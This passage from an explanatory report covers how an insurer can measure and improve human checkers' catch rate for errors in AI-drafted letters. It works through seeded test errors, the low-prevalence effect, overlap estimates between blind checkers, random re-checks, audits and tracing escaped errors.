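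Rejection rates are better for spotting changes. If one checker rejects 1% of the letters while colleagues with a similar mix reject 5%, or if rejections halve from one week to the next, somebody should read the letters and find out why. The cause could be a careless checker or a better prompt.

Very short review times show that something is wrong, since nobody can compare a letter with a policy in ten seconds. Longer times are harder to interpret. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used an AI coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a defect the automatic tests did not reveal. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, but some of the extra time probably went on the repair.

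*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new way of displaying an AI agent's work. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they have caught the errors. In the coding experiment, people rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the cases where they missed a defect. The doctors who overlooked errors in AI-drafted patient messages were similarly trusting.

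When two blind checkers disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but they can also agree and both be wrong. Two people who approve everything, for example, never disagree. If two independent checkers each catch 70% of the insurer's 50 errors, on average they will both catch 24.5 and disagree about another 21 that only one of them catches. The insurer should therefore worry more about a long run without disagreements than about a steady number of them.

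### Seeding known errors

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to put known errors into the work and count how many the checkers reject. But in the coding experiment, people fixed between 8% and 75% of the defects, depending on the task, so an organisation could raise or lower its measured catch rate considerably by choosing easier or harder errors.

The insurer should start with errors that its AI has made and recreate them in new letters, in roughly the same proportions. Errors that checkers caught in the past are a biased sample because they leave out the ones checkers missed, so the insurer should add errors that came to light later, through complaints or re-checks. Even then, seeded errors may differ from natural ones in unnoticed ways. Litvak, who planted errors in psychology papers, points out that it is unknown how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

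The way an error is seeded can make it easier to catch. When Lijo put wrong figures into financial briefs, an AI reviewer caught 89% of those copied from another company in the same brief, because the figure then appeared twice. It caught between 44% and 67% of the other kinds.

Omissions are easy to forget when making a test and may be harder to catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI models caught planted additions six to seven times as often as planted omissions. The gap may be smaller for human reviewers, but the insurer should still test them with letters that leave out the right to appeal or a deadline, and report the catch rate for those letters separately.

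A check should count as catching an error only if the checker rejects the output. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, but they often left their own ratings unchanged even when they seemed to recognise a problem. At the insurer, a checker who feels uneasy about a letter containing an error but approves it has still let the error through.

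#### Keeping the test letters away from customers

The safest method is to write letters to invented customers, because somebody who changes a real customer's letter may forget to correct it later.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, show how much preparation it can take to plant test cases in routine work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into a hospital's normal screening work. They gave each one a fictitious name, number and history, and blocked it from the official results. Radiologists who tried to file a final abnormal report on one learned that it was a test case. None reported recognising a test case before that.

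The insurer would need invented claims and policies for the checkers to look up. Somebody who doesn't check letters should keep the list of test letters, and the release software should block every letter on it, even if the checkers approve it. The accounts and payment systems should exclude the invented claims. At the end of each week, the person who keeps the list should account for every test letter.

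#### Being fair to the checkers

The radiologists in the mammogram study had agreed to take part. An employer should at least tell checkers that test letters will appear, what they are for and who will see the results, though it need not say when. Secret tests may produce a realistic figure once, but they give checkers a reason to distrust the people running them.

Airports use such tests routinely. Under Threat Image Projection, software adds a picture of a weapon or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag, then notifies the security screener afterwards that it was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take further training.

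The insurer will rarely have enough test letters per person to set such a standard. Suppose one checker catches 16 of 20 seeded errors and another catches 12. Two equally good checkers can easily differ by that much by chance, so the gap doesn't justify a warning or a smaller bonus. The insurer should first find out whether both missed the same errors, which would suggest a problem with the instructions or the sources.

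The ICO's *Human review*, guidance for organisations that use automated decisions, suggests "mystery shopping" to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. A reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives deliberately misleading information. This tests whether people keep to a correct judgement under pressure, which seeded letters don't measure. Because the test deceives the reviewer, a full explanation afterwards is even more important.

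#### Reading the result

If *c* is the share of seeded errors caught and *n* is the number seeded, the 95% range is approximately

*c* ± 1.96 × √(*c* × (1 − *c*) / *n*)

If the insurer's checkers catch 14 of 20 seeded errors, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. With 70 of 100 caught, the range narrows to roughly 61% to 79%. Narrowing it to five points either way would take more than 300 seeded errors.

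The insurer could add ten test letters a week for ten weeks and use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors get through. Checking the test letters would cost €300, plus the time to write them. If the first checkers catch 35 real errors a week, a catch rate of 79% would mean that about 9 others go out each week, and a rate of 61% would mean about 22. This range is wide, but it is far more useful for estimating missed errors than 1,000 approvals.

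### People miss more when faults are rare

Seeding also has to happen during ordinary work, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* mentions an artificial baggage-screening task in which the share of targets missed quadrupled when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%.

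Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed more cancers when cancer was rare. During normal screening, where about 1% of cases had cancer, including the added test cases, the radiologists missed 30% of the 50 known cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal screening.

The two settings also differed in that the radiologists knew the later session was an experiment. But that would more plausibly have made them less careful, because no patient depended on the result. An insurer that tested its checkers in a training session where 50 of the 100 letters were faulty could get a similarly flattering figure.

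*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, possibly because studies with weak results went unpublished.

The effect was larger in experiments that told people after every item whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Summaries after a block of items had no reliable effect. The insurer should therefore avoid telling checkers they were right each time they approve a sound letter.

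#### Does this apply to AI-written text?

The experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined used medical images, simulated baggage, objects, shapes and letters of the alphabet, but no prose. Checking a deductible against a policy differs from looking for a weapon in a picture because the checker knows which figure to look up.

*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) extends the idea to cybersecurity and considers how an attacker might exploit it. The test of AI-drafted patient messages gave every doctor the same share of faulty drafts, so it can't show what would have happened with fewer faulty ones. Lijo's experiment varied the error rate, but its reviewer was an AI model. No published experiment seems to measure how people's catch rate for AI-written text changes with the share of faulty drafts.

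The insurer should still allow for the possibility that checkers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If the first checker has already removed most of the errors, the second sees them in 1.5% of letters and may catch less than 70% of them for that reason alone. A better model could have the same effect. If errors fell from 50 to 10 a week but the miss rate rose from 30% to 50%, five errors would go out each week instead of the three the insurer expected.

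#### Could test letters make the checkers better?

Seeded errors might help reviewers catch more real faults by making faults less rare. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a T among shapes resembling an L. The T appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with a known T, followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. When they had to look for either a T or an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the added trials.

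If this holds for letters, seeding only wrong amounts would make the checkers better at catching wrong amounts but do little for missing clauses. It would also raise the measured catch rate for amounts above what the insurer would get without the test. The benefit is also uncertain in practice. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that screening with inserted test cases did not detect more than double screening did.

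Occasional reminders may wear off quickly. In the coding experiment, people who had just seen the agent's code visibly fail fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the next task. A second group, who had one correct task in between, fixed only one of 11. That group had only six people, but a test run the day after an embarrassing mistake could overstate how much reviewers usually catch.

### Estimating the total from the overlap

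Two blind checkers can provide an estimate without any seeded errors. Suppose they read the same batch of letters and find 30 and 28 real errors, of which 21 are the same. The second checker has then found 21 of the first checker's 30, or 70%. If the second checker caught 70% of all the errors, and that came to 28, there must be 40 in total:

estimated total = 30 × 28 ÷ 21 = 40

Together the checkers found 30 + 28 − 21 = 37 of an estimated 40 errors, leaving about three undetected. Because the numbers are small, chance alone could put the true total as high as about 44.

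Before the calculation, somebody has to remove the false alarms and check that each match concerns the same error, not just the same letter. The checkers must also have had the same task. If one looks mainly at figures and the other mainly at clauses, few of their findings will match and the estimate will be too high.

The more serious problem is that the method assumes the checkers miss errors independently. In the earlier example, ten of the insurer's 50 errors came from wrong entries in the claims record, which both checkers relied on. Each checker found 35 of the other 40, and both found about 30.6 of the same errors. The formula gives 35 × 35 ÷ 30.6, or 40, so the estimate leaves out the ten errors that neither could see.

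Errors that are merely difficult to find have a similar effect. In the example with 25 obvious and 25 subtle errors, each checker finds 35, and about 27.6 of these are the same errors. The estimated total is then about 44 instead of 50, so the insurer would think that two errors remained when there were nearly eight.

*Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) describes a case from a project to transcribe old French medical directories. A pair of AI models read each entry, and the system accepted their answer if they agreed. One doctor's name, Taibout, had a hyphen at a line break that looked like a faded letter. Two models from different developers both read it as "Taitbout". Another pair disagreed, but the person who settled the dispute also chose "Taitbout". The error went through because the first pair and the person all misread the page in the same way.

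The overlap estimate is therefore best read as a minimum for the number of errors that remain. If it is high, the insurer should act on it, but an estimate near zero is only weak evidence that few errors remain. The insurer already has two people checking its high-risk letters blind, so the calculation takes almost no extra work.

### Re-checking a random sample of approved letters

To find errors that both checkers missed, a third person has to check a random sample of approved letters against the original documents. This measures the errors the AI really makes, including some that nobody thought to seed.

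When errors are rare, a small sample may contain none. If 1.5% of approved letters are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 22% chance of containing no faulty letter. Lijo applies a simple statistical rule to AI work. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below *q*, an organisation must check roughly 3 ÷ *q* letters and find no errors.

| Error rate the insurer wants to rule out | Letters that must all be correct | Cost at €3 each |
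|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 60 | €180 |
| 1.5% or more | 200 | €600 |
| 0.5% or more | 600 | €1,800 |
| 0.05% or more | 6,000 | €18,000 |

Yi re-checked 60 entries on which the models had agreed and found no errors. By this rule, that shows an error rate below about 5%. Yi's calculation, which assumed the models were independent, put the rate below 0.4%, and confirming that would have taken about 750 clean entries. The insurer would need roughly the sample in the last row of the table to confirm that its filter lets through only one inappropriate letter every two weeks. A seeded test of the filter would take much less work.

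Measuring an error rate takes even more letters than ruling one out. To estimate a rate of 1.5% to within half a percentage point, the insurer would have to re-check about 2,270 letters. It could sample them over several months, which also helps because letters written on the same morning may all share one mistake or all be free of it.

The person who re-checks the letters must be better at finding errors than the people whose work they are measuring. If that person notices only 70% of the errors, 200 clean letters rule out error rates above 2.1%, rather than above 1.5%. They should have more time and the documents the customer sent in. If each re-check took 12 minutes instead of four, the costs in the table would triple.

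Results also depend on what the re-checker counts as an error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports a five-country study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written medical notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. In another study the paper cites, the measured rate fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when researchers gave one AI judge a different criterion. The insurer should set its definition of a material error before anyone reads the sample, and keep that definition for year-to-year comparisons.

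The EDPS warns that re-checks after a decision come too late for people the decision has harmed, and that errors affecting a small group can go unnoticed. The insurer could draw separate random samples of refusals, health claims and letters in each language. It can re-check more of the high-risk letters if it weights the results by how common each type is.

### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor should ask to see how checkers dealt with particular letters, since a policy and a list of approvals show only what was supposed to happen. CAQ's advice covers the reviewer's competence and authority, how often they review, and the information they use. CAQ also says that asking managers is not enough.

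For the insurer, a useful request would include:

- the results of seeded tests, with the missed errors and the way somebody chose them;
- a random sample of approved letters with their sources, which the auditor can check again;
- rejected letters, the reasons for rejecting them, and the versions that finally went out;
- errors that customers or staff discovered after release;
- every letter that went out through the emergency route.

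The auditor should draw the sample, because a manager may choose letters with tidy records. The approval record shows which source each checker says they used, and the auditor can open that source to see whether it supports the letter. The auditor should also follow a few rejected letters to see what the customer finally received. If a customer received a wrong amount that a checker had rejected, the organisation ignored an error the checker had caught.

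The EDPS recommends regular outside audits that also cover training, the screens checkers use, and whether checkers form their own view before seeing the system's. An auditor can test the last of these by watching someone work for an hour. The ICO suggests logging the reasons for human decisions and having a way to re-review those decisions if a reviewer turns out to be unreliable. Without such a log, the insurer might have to re-check everything that reviewer had approved.

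### Tracing an error that got through

When a customer reports a wrong letter, the insurer should find out which step failed before adding another. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes three conditions for effective oversight: people can detect the error, the person responsible can identify it, and that person's intervention works. The table lists what the insurer can look up for each condition, and for failures that happen before or after the check.

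| What the insurer finds | What failed | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The approved letter was right, but a different version went out | Release | Block unapproved versions |
| Nobody checked the letter | Selection, or the emergency route | Change which letters need a check |
| The letter matched a source that was wrong | Source data | Check the entry when somebody makes it, or use another source |
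| The checker never opened the source | Time or effort | Allow more time and give individual feedback |
| The checker opened the source and still approved the letter | Knowledge or attention | Choose another checker or change the method |
| The checker objected, but the letter went out | Authority | Remove the power to override the checker |

Suppose a letter gives a deductible of €300 when the deductible in the policy is €500. The approved and released versions are identical, and the checker opened the claims record, which also lists €300. More training for the checker would not help, because the record itself is wrong. The insurer should find out who entered €300 and search for other letters that used the same record.

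*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a log of defects found in AI-generated research work that would also suit letters. It would record what kind of human review the output had, how far AI assisted the reviewer, how serious the defect was and how long it took to discover. The time to discovery matters because recent months look better than they are. If customers take three months to notice a wrong deductible, few of November's errors will be in the log by December.

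Tracing an error to its source is harder when an AI agent did the work, because one early mistake can affect many later actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists missing records as a separate problem, which can delay detection and lead people to blame the wrong step. An insurer that keeps only the agent's final letter may never learn whether the agent misread the policy or opened the wrong one.

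### Dropping, moving or strengthening a check

One escaped error is weak evidence about how well a check works, because a checker who catches 70% of the insurer's errors still misses 15 every week. The insurer should decide in advance which results would make it change something, so that it doesn't react to every complaint or explain away every bad test.

A check is a candidate for removal when the errors it can still catch cost less than the check itself. Suppose an error in a routine letter costs the insurer and the customer €400 on average. By the earlier formula for the cost per error caught, a second check then stops paying for itself when the share of faulty letters reaching it falls below €3 / (0.7 × €400), or about 1.1%. A sample of about 280 letters with no errors would show that the rate is below this threshold. But if the true rate were 0.75%, the insurer would have only a 12%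 chance of drawing such a sample, so it would usually need a larger one that allows for a few errors. Finding one error in 280 letters would not prove that the check was worth keeping.

Lijo gives an example in which an AI reviewer was unnecessary. An AI model wrote 140 financial briefs without an error, which puts its error rate below about 2.1%. At the costs Lijo set, review was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%. This result applies only to this model and this kind of brief.

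A supplier's accuracy score cannot replace such a sample. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

The insurer should keep a check that protects against severe or irreversible harm even if it rarely finds anything. After a year without a leaked diagnosis, the check may be unnecessary, or the insurer may have been lucky.

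Moving a check makes sense when escaped errors repeatedly trace back to the same source. If eight of the last 12 escaped errors came from wrong entries in the claims record, the second checker would do more good verifying those entries before the AI drafts the letters. Likewise, if the second checker finds almost nothing in acknowledgements but many errors in refusals, the checking hours should go to refusals.

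Organisations should decide how to strengthen a check by looking at which kinds of error get through. Suppose the insurer's checkers catch 34 of 40 seeded errors in amounts but only 6 of 20 seeded omissions. Even with samples this small, they are clearly worse at catching omissions. Adding another checker with the same instructions would probably leave many of the same omissions uncaught, so a list of required contents is the better first step. The insurer can then seed another 20 omissions to see whether the list helped, though a sample that small would show only a large improvement.

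Each of these changes makes the old measurements less reliable. A first checker may work harder when no colleague checks the work after them, as people did in the Berlin experiments, and a new model may make kinds of errors that the seeded test did not include. The insurer should therefore keep re-checking a small random sample after it drops a check, and repeat the seeded test whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the checkers' instructions.
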